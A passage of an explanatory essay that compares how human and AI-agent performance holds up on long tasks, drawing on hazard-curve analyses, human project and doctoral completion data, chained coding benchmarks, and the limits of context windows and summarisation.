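The proof generalizes the example of the two groups of people. It assumes that every task has a constant hazard, but that some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Both risky and safe tasks produce successes at short lengths, but almost all the successes at long lengths come from the safe ones, so the overall success rate falls more slowly than it would if all tasks had the same constant hazard. Zhao showed that a suitable mix of tasks produces exactly METR's logistic curve, for any b up to 1, or exactly Hamilton's Weibull curve,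 for any shape parameter up to 1.

If tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted shape of 0.37 shows only that the shape within each task is at least 0.37. It might be 0.37, which would mean a falling hazard, but it could equally be 1 or 2. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varying difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, which would have counted as a falling hazard under Hamilton's method. Ord had raised the same possibility for AI agents in a 2025 footnote.

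Repeated attempts can help to separate these explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that an agent succeeds twice at a task equals its chance of succeeding once at tasks twice as long. If the hazard rises, that match comes at tasks less than twice as long. Zhao's main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's original data and for nine of ten in the January 2026 data. That is the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer data that people had been timed on, the evidence for a rising hazard was no longer clear for any of the ten models.

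This test is hard to run on people because someone who has solved a problem already knows the answer, and a second person brings different abilities. The human shape of 0.37 will therefore stay difficult to interpret even if METR collects many more timings.

Repeated attempts also don't test the assumption that the first part of a long task is as hard as it would be on its own. Zhao tested this with an arithmetic exercise. A model started with a given number and, at each step, multiplied the result so far by an entry from one list of coefficients and added an entry from another. The exercise had either 24 or 48 steps, and the first 24 were identical in both versions.

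In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 such exercises eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. It did better with the shorter version on 65 exercises and worse on 17. For a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps reduced success on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points.

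The longer lists seem to have caused most of the trouble for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. So the model could still do the arithmetic in the later steps, but the long version had made it harder.

These were small models doing one artificial exercise, and people may respond differently. A programmer might do January's work worse if they had to keep the whole year's specification in mind, or better if they had more time to plan. Either way, comparing how many people finish one-month and one-year projects would mix the effect of starting a bigger project with the effect of having worked on it for longer. Hamilton could be right that people's hazard falls as they work, but METR's curve is not evidence for it.

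### Long tasks known only from their successes

For tasks that take years, even the time a human needs becomes hard to define. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, so METR's method would rate it as a seven-year task. But seven years is how long the one successful attempt took, after other mathematicians had failed for more than three centuries. It would be strange to conclude that a good mathematician can prove such a theorem in that time.

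Suppose that 100 mathematicians each attempt a conjecture of this kind, and five succeed after seven years. The human time is seven years and the human success rate is 5%. An AI that could prove 20% of such conjectures would succeed four times as often as the mathematicians, but it would fall short of a seven-year horizon at 50% reliability. An AI with that horizon would succeed ten times as often as they did. Requiring a 50% success rate at every task length could therefore mean asking AI to do something that people have never done.

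METR's shorter tasks have the same bias, but METR knows how many attempts at them failed, and ErnestScribbler could account for those failures. Nobody keeps a similar count for the hardest long projects. Most of the mathematicians who gave up on Fermat's Last Theorem left no record, and neither did most of the students who hoped to build a global company from a dorm room.

A large bridge may also take seven years, but once construction is under way, the builders will very probably finish it. People would look almost perfectly reliable on a test of seven-year tasks made up of bridges, and hopeless on one made up of famous conjectures. Human time alone doesn't determine which test is right, so whether people have a seven-year horizon has no definite answer until someone chooses the tasks.

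### Errors that nobody can undo

A more general argument against infinite horizons requires no data. If each day of a project carries some chance, however small, of an irreversible mistake, the chance of avoiding every such mistake falls towards zero as the days add up. No worker, human or artificial, could then have an unbounded horizon in the absolute sense.

Small daily risks matter over a year. If the chance of a fatal mistake is 0.5% a day, 29% of projects survive 250 working days. If it is 0.1%, 78% survive the year, but only 8% survive ten years.

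One reply is that people correct their errors. The proof Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. Whether a mistake is fatal depends on whether someone notices it in time to fix it. Firms add protection by reviewing work and replacing staff. All of this lowers the daily risk, though supporters of the argument can respond that no method of correction reduces it to zero.

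The daily risk of a fatal mistake doesn't have to reach zero for the success rate to level off. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a day in the first year and halves each year after that, because the team gets to know the system and makes its riskiest decisions early. Then 78% of projects survive the first year, 88% of those survive the second, and 94% of those survive the third. About 61% of projects never suffer a fatal mistake, however long the work goes on.

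Few real projects can keep reducing their risk like this forever. Budgets get cut and competitors appear however well the team knows its work. If such dangers keep the daily risk above some fixed level, the original argument holds and the horizon is finite, but it may be too long to matter. With a constant risk of 0.01% per working day, half of all projects would survive for about 28 years, which is most of a career. The argument makes a literally infinite human horizon unlikely, but it gives no reason to expect trouble on projects that last a month or a year.

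### How often people finish long work

Records of real projects show that people often fall short on long work, though "failure" can mean different things. The best-known figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, including railways, dams and Olympic Games. Only 8.5% of the projects met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% met both and also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

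These figures mostly measure bad forecasting. If a railway opens two years late, the builders have still completed it, and METR's method would probably give them credit, since it doesn't penalize an agent for how long it runs. The data may also miss some of the worst failures, because a project's final cost is known only if someone completes it. Thousands of people work on a railway, so its delays are little evidence of how long any one of them can work effectively.

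Software projects are closer to the programmer's year on the billing system. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011) and found that costs exceeded the budget by 27% on average. One project in six went about 200% over budget and almost 70% over schedule. A manager who assumes that good programmers can handle a large project is therefore usually right that they will produce something, but takes a substantial risk of a very large cost overrun. Here too, failure means missing a plan that may have been unrealistic from the start.

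Business survival has a clearer endpoint. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new business establishments close within a year, about half last five years and about a third last ten. The annual risk of closing falls from around 20% in the first year to around 7% between the fifth and tenth years. This looks like Hamilton's falling hazard, and it has the same two explanations. Owners may learn to run their businesses better, or weak businesses may close first, so that those remaining are stronger.

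A business can also close without failing, for example when its owner retires, sells up or finds a better job. Brian Headd, an economist at the US Small Business Administration, found in 2003 that about a third of owners whose businesses had closed considered them successful at closing. A business has no natural finishing point, so survival figures measure how long people continue rather than whether they complete a task of a given length.

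Doctorates come closest to a test of individuals. One person is mainly responsible for a project that takes years, and the university has already selected that person for doing well at shorter work such as courses and exams. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, followed students who entered doctoral programs at North American universities in the early 1990s. About 57% had earned the degree within ten years, according to its report *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (2008). Some of the others were still enrolled, and some had left for work they preferred, so 43% overstates how many couldn't finish. Even so, the completion rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone who is good at short academic work can be relied on to complete long projects. Finishing also depends on persistence and other traits that exams measure poorly.

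The doctoral figures don't show where a person's limit lies, because finding it would require comparing the same kind of work at different lengths. The closest comparison available is between fields. Humanities doctorates usually take longer than engineering ones, and 49% of humanities students finished within ten years, compared with 64% in engineering. Longer projects may be harder to finish, but the ten-year cutoff also counts more against the slower field, and engineering students tend to have better funding and more closely supervised projects.

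## The case that short-task skill carries over to long work in people but not in AI agents

When a manager assigns a good programmer to the billing system for a year, the manager relies on abilities that nobody has tested. The programmer will need to remember in June why they chose a database in February, notice when a test passes for the wrong reason, and set aside a minor repair when customers start getting the wrong invoices. A day's work requires little of this. But most people who can do a day's work can do the rest too, because the same brain learned both over one life. This lets the manager infer the untested abilities from the programmer's shorter work.

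An AI agent gets its abilities mostly from text and short, graded exercises. It might therefore have all the abilities needed for a day of programming but few of the additional ones needed for a year of it. If so, its success on short tasks is weaker evidence that it can do long ones than the same success would be for a person.

Someone who holds this view can accept that competent people have practically unlimited horizons. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of people who pass a one-day test also have the other abilities needed for long work, and that any person or AI agent that passes and has these abilities finishes a year-long project 80% of the time. A person who passes the test then has a 76% chance of finishing the project. If only 20% of the AI agents that pass have the other abilities, an agent that passes has a 16% chance.

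### Work trials

Employers often hire someone for years after a trial of a week or less. They would presumably stop if people who did well for a week kept proving unable to do the job. AI agents can already pass many such trials, including the coding exercises that firms set for applicants. They also do well on short intelligence tests, but they can take over far fewer jobs than the same results would suggest for a person.

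Some of that gap comes from skills the trial didn't test, rather than from the length of the work. On the first morning, a new programmer may have to work out what a customer wants or find the colleague who knows where the old invoices are. A trial can leave these tasks out because almost any applicant could do them. If an agent fails at them, the trial was too narrow, which is a different problem from a short horizon.

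METR's tasks are also self-contained and automatically scored, which makes them look more like trial exercises than ordinary work. An agent with a 27-hour horizon on them may therefore be unable to do three days of a real job.

This argument is compatible with very fast growth later on. An agent that could handle a real week of a programmer's job, with its vague requests and interruptions, could plausibly chain such weeks together with only slight changes. By then, though, its horizon on METR's tasks might be several months. Real work could therefore stop getting much harder beyond some length, even if an agent with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks has not yet reached that point.

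### How well short tests predict people's work

Psychologists who study hiring have measured how well short tests predict job performance, and work trials do less well than employers' habits suggest. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues put the correlation with job performance at 0.33 for work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, and 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability. Structured interviews did best, at 0.42. The standard figures had been 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for ability tests. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers see only the performance of the people they hire.

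A correlation of 0 would mean that test scores don't help predict job performance, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly. At 0.33, differences in test scores account for about 11% of the differences in performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, an applicant in the top half on the work sample has a 61% chance of being in the top half on the job, compared with 50% for an applicant picked at random. A firm that hired only the top-scoring tenth of applicants would get people whose average performance was at about the 72nd percentile, which is a worthwhile gain, though many of them would still disappoint.

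How fast someone works in a short test can be a poor guide to how fast they do the same task every day. In *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*, Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli (1988) compared the everyday speed of 1,370 supermarket cashiers, which the stores' registers recorded, with their speed on a standard set of groceries when asked to do their best. The correlation between the two speeds was 0.14 for new cashiers and 0.32 for experienced ones. A new cashier in the faster half on the test had only a 54% chance of being in the faster half at work.

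Cashiers don't need any extra skill to scan groceries all day. But they can evidently work faster for a few minutes than they choose to over a shift, and the difference varies from person to person. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and Daniel Whitman, found a correlation of 0.42 between the two across many kinds of work, so workers' rankings on one can still differ considerably from their rankings on the other.

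These findings are consistent with the claim that people who can do short work can also do long work. A correlation reflects how people rank against each other, whereas the manager mainly wants to know whether the programmer can do the job at all. If 95% of those hired do it acceptably, hiring may go well even if a trial is nearly useless for ranking them. The studies also leave out most of the people who would fail both the test and the job, since they rarely apply. And a work sample usually lasts hours at most, so the research provides little evidence about projects that take a year.

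In one respect, the low correlations in the personnel research support the argument they seemed to threaten. If a trial by itself predicts so little, the manager's confidence must depend heavily on references, past jobs and what employers know about people in general. Employers have no such background knowledge about a new AI model, so the same trial leaves them much less certain.

### People who have one set of abilities without the other

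In rare cases, people do well on short tests but cannot organize their lives. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio (1985), in *Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition After Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation*, described EVR, an accountant who had a brain tumor removed when he was 35. The surgery damaged both frontal lobes. Afterwards he scored well above average on intelligence tests and could discuss business and moral problems sensibly. But he lost a series of jobs because he was late and disorganized, and he went bankrupt after a business venture that others had warned him against. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, as he compared menus and seating plans and drove past each place to see how busy it was.

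In *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man*, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) tested for this kind of difficulty in three people with head injuries and at least average intelligence. In one test, the patients went to a shopping street with a list of errands, such as buying a loaf of bread, finding out the price of tomatoes and being at a certain place 15 minutes after the start. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little as possible. In another, they had 15 minutes to do some of each of six simple exercises, such as arithmetic and naming pictures.

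Each of these tasks would have been easy for the patients on its own, but all three patients did much worse than healthy volunteers at fitting the tasks together, and they often stayed too long on one. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor motivation as an explanation, as well as the poor memory for past events seen in amnesia. They concluded that the patients could form an intention but failed to recall it later unless something around them reminded them.

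Four patients are enough to show that a person can lose one of the two sets of abilities and keep the other. They can't show how often this happens, because the researchers wrote about them for their striking contrast in abilities. They also don't establish that only a single ability was missing, since a large injury can damage several. For AI, the cases are only an analogy. They make it plausible that a system could reason well and still be unable to run a project, but they don't show that any given model is like this.

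The patients had difficulty when they had several things to do and had to decide for themselves when to switch. This did not depend on the work being long, since the errands took half an hour or less. An AI agent with a similar weakness could fail at thirty minutes of errands and still complete an eight-hour task with one clear goal. METR's horizons might not reflect the weakness, because most of the tasks used to measure them have a single goal.

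### Long tasks with nothing to plan

A model may also fail at long work when it has been told exactly what to do and every step is easy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a running sum. Each model had a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between -99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

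Short tests can be misleading here even if the model lacks nothing in particular. With a constant failure hazard and no self-correction, a model that gets each step right with probability p can complete H steps with probability s, where

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With s at 50%, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a horizon of about 693. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, even though their horizons differ by a factor of ten.

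The models did worse than this. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on each new turn also fell. Sinha and colleagues suspected that models were imitating their own errors, so they varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but they also got worse when it had many.

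People mostly don't seem to share models' tendency to make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. A bookkeeper who finds last week's sums full of errors is more likely to take extra care than to start making more. A likely cause of the tendency in models is that they learn largely by predicting how a text will continue, and a text full of wrong sums usually continues with another wrong sum.

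But the weakness disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 could add only a handful of numbers, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could add more than a hundred. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Few people could do that in their heads. Sinha and colleagues tested no people, although they remark that humans usually improve with practice.

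The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can fail on long tasks in ways that short tests don't predict, but it does little to show that such failures will last. Reasoning did not remove every effect of length, since Zhao later found that longer exercises made small models worse at the first half. Sinha and colleagues consider success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

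### The same coding tasks, singly and in sequence

Software offers a closer comparison with the programmer's year. Researchers can ask an agent to make a series of changes that developers made to a real program, and test it in two ways. In the first, the agent attempts each change separately, starting from the developers' own correct code. In the second, it makes the changes in order, building on its own earlier work. If skill at short tasks carried over fully, the agent would do about equally well both ways.

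*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark also known as *EvoClaw*, tested agents on 98 substantial changes to seven open-source projects, both separately and in sequence. The score rewards agents for adding the required features and penalizes them for breaking existing ones. Leading models scored over 80% on separate changes, but the best score in sequence was 38%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but they increasingly failed to keep old ones working.

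*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller drop on series of about three related bug fixes. Seven models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when building on the developers' earlier fixes, but 36.5% when building on the models' own. Letting agents keep the whole conversation from earlier bugs raised the lower rate only to 36.9%, so forgetting their earlier work explains little of the drop.

The largest of these studies, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), covers ten recent models and 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent handled each request in a separate conversation and was not told that it was part of a chain. Hidden tests checked its work on every request, but the agent never received the results.

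| Study | What the figures measure | Singly | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Score for adding features without breaking others | over 80% | 38% at best |
| Jin and colleagues | Bugs fixed, average of seven models | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| Cuadron and Gupta | Requests completed, average of ten models | about 95% | 74% |

Cuadron and Gupta give more prominence to another comparison, in which agents completed 95% of single requests but only 51% of whole chains. Compounding failures make this drop look worse than it is. If an agent had an independent 95% chance on each of the 20 requests and made no repairs, it would complete the whole chain only 36% of the time. The agents did better because they sometimes repaired earlier mistakes. The fall from 95% to 74% on individual requests is more informative, since simple compounding cannot explain it.

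One possible explanation is that agents write code that works but is hard to build on. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had four older models extend code that already passed its tests. The models usually did worse when that code was written by an agent rather than a person, by as much as 13 percentage points. Cuadron and Gupta found an average difference of only one point with newer models. The tasks were different, so the smaller gap may not be an improvement over time, but poor style probably isn't why recent agents fail on chains.

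The main cause seems to be uncaught mistakes. After one such mistake, agents failed the next request 9 to 19 percentage points more often than when they started the same request from the developers' code. They eventually fixed only 14 to 33% of their test failures. They were also poor at judging finished work. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Some accepted nearly everything, while others rejected about half of the correct code.

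The ability to tell whether work is right is a good candidate for something people bring to long projects and agents lack. It would matter much more on a year-long project than on a one-day task that someone checks at the end. But human reviewers also miss many bugs, and nobody gave them the same code for comparison.

Success on single requests also does little to predict which agents will do well on chains. Starting from the developers' code, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 94.8% of requests and Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, completed 95.1%, but Opus 5 finished 62% of the chains and Kimi K3 only 44%. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.43, much like the correlations for people. That figure depends almost entirely on Claude Opus 5.5, which was the best at both, and is roughly zero without it. But all ten models completed between 93% and 97% of single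 requests, a range too narrow to show which would do better on chains, however closely short and long performance are related.

Agents are quickly getting better at chains. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, finished 39% of them, and Opus 5.5, released in September, finished 67%. Their success on single requests rose only from 94.6% to 96.5%. Such a large gain on chains in four months would be surprising if AI models entirely lacked the abilities needed for long work.

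*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports less hopeful results. Its agents write a program from scratch and then extend it several times as the requirements change. None of the 15 models got through any of the 36 problems without failing a test, and the best model met all the requirements so far at only 14.8% of the stages. By November 2026 the highest figure on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* was 16.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which finished 53% of Cuadron and Gupta's chains. Some of the difference between those two figures probably comes from how demanding the hidden tests are. But even counting only the tests for the newest requirements, the best model in the paper passed all of them at just 28% of stages. The paper didn't test each stage separately with correct code as the starting point, so its results can't show how much of the difficulty comes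 from doing the stages in sequence.

The comparison with people is indirect. As the agents extended their programs, complexity became more concentrated in already complicated functions in 77% of cases, compared with 53% of 473 human-written projects. The agents' code also got worse faster, but they were adding whole features to small new programs, while many of the human projects were large and mature, so a single change would make much less difference to them.

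No programmers have attempted any of these sequences under the same conditions. The original developers' code passes the tests because the tests come from that code, and the developers had users and colleagues to tell them when something broke. The agents in the BOBA experiment had no such help. Telling them only that a request had failed, and giving them one chance to repair it, raised the share of chains they finished from 51 to 59%. If programmers working without any feedback also fell from 95 to 74% on individual requests, the drop would be a general hazard of unchecked work and wouldn't show that AI agents lack something people have.

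## Memory

When the programmer on the billing system comes back to work one day in June, they need to know why they chose a certain database in February, which customers they have already moved over and what they promised the finance department. People usually manage this partly by remembering and partly by checking the code, their email and their notes, which an AI agent can read too. The comparison with AI agents therefore depends a good deal on how much people rely on their own memory. Whether people also get better at the job over the year is a separate question.

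### How people keep hold of a project

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for about four items by a common estimate. Long-term memory holds far more and can keep it for decades, but people often need a cue, such as a familiar file name, to recall something.

Experts seem to do better than a four-item limit allows. Some chess masters can play whole games without seeing the board. In *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995), Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that, with practice, people learn to store new information in long-term memory in an organized way, along with cues that retrieve it quickly, so working memory has to hold only the cues. Part of their evidence came from experiments that interrupted readers partway through a text with an unrelated task. The readers took slightly longer to read the next sentence but understood the text just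 as well.

This skill depends on knowing the subject. Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, in *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, describe it as available to experts in their own field. Hambrick (1998), summarizing the theory, cites an estimate that chess masters know as many as 100,000 arrangements of pieces. A good programmer who has never worked on billing would have to learn much of that subject first. In a rival theory, experts fit new details into patterns they already know. Delaney (2018) found that psychologists still needed models precise enough to test the two theories against each other. Under either theory, an expert's usable memory for a project is far larger than four items.

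### How programmers resume interrupted work

Even so, programmers rarely resume work straight from memory. Parnin and Rugaber (2009), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analyzed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers, counting a new session after any break of 15 minutes or more. In sessions with edits, programmers made the first edit within a minute only 10% of the time and took more than half an hour about 30% of the time.

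In more detailed recordings of 12 of the programmers, they began editing without looking at any other part of the program in only 7.5% of sessions. They usually visited between two and twelve places first, and seven on average. In only about one session in six did they go back to the code they had last changed, but they were quicker when they did, resuming within a minute 35% of the time.

These figures overstate the effect of forgetting, since the recordings can't separate resuming an old task from thinking about a new one. Still, they suggest that programmers rebuild much of their understanding of a project by rereading it. They remember where to look and what the code is for.

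Programmers leave themselves reminders. According to *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure* (Parnin and Rugaber, 2012), they write "TODO" comments in the code, stick notes to their desks and send themselves email. Some deliberately leave an error that stops the program from compiling, because they can't overlook it the next day.

For *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2010), DeLine and Parnin surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on note-taking. In a laboratory test that followed, programmers who had an automatic record of what they had been doing before an interruption completed their tasks at twice the rate of those who had only their own notes. People evidently don't always write down what they will need, and an AI agent that depends on its own notes could have the same problem.

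### People who cannot carry a project overnight

Severe amnesia can impair long-term memory without reducing intelligence. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with epilepsy, who afterwards could form almost no new memories of events. Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957) that his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could hold a conversation, but he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and reread the same magazines without finding them familiar.

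Someone in his condition might do well at a task that takes a few minutes, but without help he could not replace a billing system, because each morning he would not remember starting. A worker needs some way to keep track of a project from one day to the next.

External records can sometimes make up for a severely impaired memory. *Coping with Amnesia* (Barbara Wilson, J.C. and Evelyn Hughes, 1997) describes how J.C., who became severely amnesic as a law student, built up a system of notebooks, recorded messages and alarms over about ten years. He came to live alone and work for himself. His case was unusually successful, and he had an intact intellect and a lot of support. The British musician Clive Wearing, whose memories lasted only seconds after a brain infection, also kept a diary. He filled it with entries saying that he had just woken up for the first time, and crossed out the earlier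 ones because he did not believe them.

Notes help only if their owner remembers to read them and trusts them. Software can remove the need to remember by loading the notes into an AI agent's context every time it starts. Deciding which notes to trust is harder, because an agent that believes every note will repeat its old mistakes, while one that doubts them all has to redo the work.

### What an agent has instead

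A language model's parameters normally don't change while it works, so they store no new information about the project. At each step, the scaffold gives the model a text containing its instructions, the task, and all its actions and their results so far. The model writes its next action, such as opening a file or running a test. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the next step.

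All of this has to fit in the context window. Developers measure windows in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. That is about the length of *War and Peace* and *Great Expectations* together. Within its window, an agent's memory is closer to an enormous working memory than to Molaison's few minutes of recall.

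When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold typically prompts the model to summarize its progress. It then starts a new conversation with the original task and the summary, and discards the rest. Developers call this compaction. The agent can also write notes to files, such as a list of decisions and the reasons for them, which remain available each time the conversation restarts. It can also search old records for a word or a topic and read only the passages it finds. An agent that needs to know about February's database can look up the relevant email instead of keeping it in the context window until June.

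### How many tokens a project takes

To estimate roughly how long the window alone would last, suppose a person reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens, or about 30,000 words, a day.

| Length of project | Tokens at 40,000 a day | Million-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| One month (30 days) | 1.2 million | 1.2 |
| One year | 14.6 million | about 15 |
| Three years | about 44 million | 44 |
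| Ten years | 146 million | 146 |

The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives one million. Google's Gemini 4 models take 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox (2026). At 40,000 tokens a day, any of these windows would fill up in under four weeks. A programmer's month of 21 working days would come to 840,000 tokens, which would just fit.

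A few windows are larger. xAI's Grok 4.20 takes two million tokens, according to LM Market Cap's *Large Context Window AI Models*. Meta's Llama 4 Scout is advertised with a window of ten million, but the same list shows it offered with 1.3 million. LLM Reference's *Concepts & capability filters* lists a model with a window of 100 million tokens, enough for almost seven years, but lists no provider that offers it.

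The daily figure could be too low or too high, so the table doesn't establish that three-year projects will become possible once windows are 44 times larger. The figure could be too low because agents often read whole files where a person would glance at a few lines, and runs of one simulated business have exceeded 20 million tokens. It could be too high because people finish their projects despite forgetting most of what they read, and the programmer has much less than a perfect record of the three years.

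Large windows are also expensive, because the model has to take account of more earlier text for every token it writes. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured three open models and found that each new token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

### What models lose in a long text

A model can't necessarily use all the text it has room for. Developers often test this by hiding a sentence in a long document and asking about it, and models do very well. Google Cloud's *Long context* guide claims that Gemini finds the right passage more than 99% of the time. But the task is easier when the question repeats words from the hidden sentence. Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed this overlap in *NoLiMa* (2025). In their test, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 99% accuracy on short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens, and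 most other models did much worse.

Newer models can handle longer texts, but they still lose accuracy as the text gets longer. On a harder test, which requires picking out one of several similar passages, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on eight kinds of long-text task. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered overall scores by 24.3% on average. The loss was 8.5% for Opus 4.6 and as much as 60.5% for another model. Models with smaller windows received texts with the middle cut out, so some of the average loss reflects missing text. For many models, understanding of code declined less than retrieval did, which is encouraging for the billing system.

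Some of the errors would be particularly awkward on a long project. *General Decision Models* reports that all three models in its 2026 comparison made the least use of evidence near the middle of a text, which is where February's decisions would be by June. Models also make things up more often with longer texts. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens were less accurate at the greater length. One of them, GLM 4.5 Air, invented answers about things that weren't in the documents 3% of the time at the shorter length and 12% at the longer one. An agent with this problem might report a promise to the finance department that nobody made.

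Scores drop most when the answer isn't in the text and the model has to work it out from a series of changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) calls this state tracking. In one of its tasks, there are 100 tables, each with three balls hidden under five cups. The text lists swaps, each between two cups, and the model must say where the balls on one table end up. Another task gives the model some program files and a long series of edits, then asks for a few lines of the final version. Across the 30 models, recall stayed fairly steady as texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while scores on the new tasks fell by up to 80%. At 512,000 tokens, even leading models often did no better than chance on the cup task.

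A person could solve the cup task with pencil and paper by crossing out each ball's old position and writing in the new one, so the list of current positions would never grow. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code and limited how much text the reasoning models could use to think. Many reached the limit by working through the swaps one at a time. An agent at work has fewer such restrictions and can open a file to check a program's current code. The result therefore applies better to information that no file records, such as which of a customer's changing requests still stand.

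None of these tests included Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and models have been improving quickly. Claude struggled with Pokémon in 2025, but Anthropic has since reported that Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, without the maps and other aids that earlier models needed. The company also says the model "stays focused across millions of tokens" and improves its work using its own notes.

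### What summaries and notes lose

If long texts cause trouble, an agent might do better by keeping its text short. Belcak and colleagues tested this on six sets of tasks that require many steps, such as fixing software, searching an encyclopedia and serving simulated customers. They had two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, summarize their work whenever the text reached a limit, set as low as 6,000 tokens. Accuracy ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history. Each model lost more than two points in at most 5 of the 22 settings.

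They went further on two of the sets, where the agent updated a short description of the current state after every action and discarded everything else. The agent worked much like a person with amnesia who reads a page of notes, does one thing, rewrites the page and forgets.

| Model and tasks | Full history | New summary after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, software fixes | 70.0% | 70.2% |
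| Opus 4.5, command-line tasks | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, software fixes | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, command-line tasks | 87.6% | 84.3% |

The agents lost remarkably little, even though their context typically peaked at only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. But the jobs were short. The median full history was between 17,000 and 32,000 tokens, less than a day's worth at the rate in the earlier table. The experiment shows that agents can summarize a morning's work well, but it is weaker evidence that they could do the same for a year's work.

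Every summary leaves something out, and a summary of earlier summaries leaves out more. An agent that used 40,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window 14 times in a year. If it summarized its context each time, and a detail had a 95% chance of surviving each summary, the detail would have a 49% chance of surviving all 14. The losses wouldn't be random, since a sensible agent keeps what looks important, but perhaps nobody knows in February which details will matter in June.

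In an example from Belcak and colleagues, an agent tosses coins for a long time and must later report the result of one particular toss. A summary of fixed length cannot hold all the results, so the agent will eventually lose the one it needs. Their remedy is to save every message in a searchable log, similar to the automatic record that helped DeLine and Parnin's programmers. People seldom have this advantage because they cannot search a transcript of their past thoughts, but an agent with a log still has to realize that there is something to look up.

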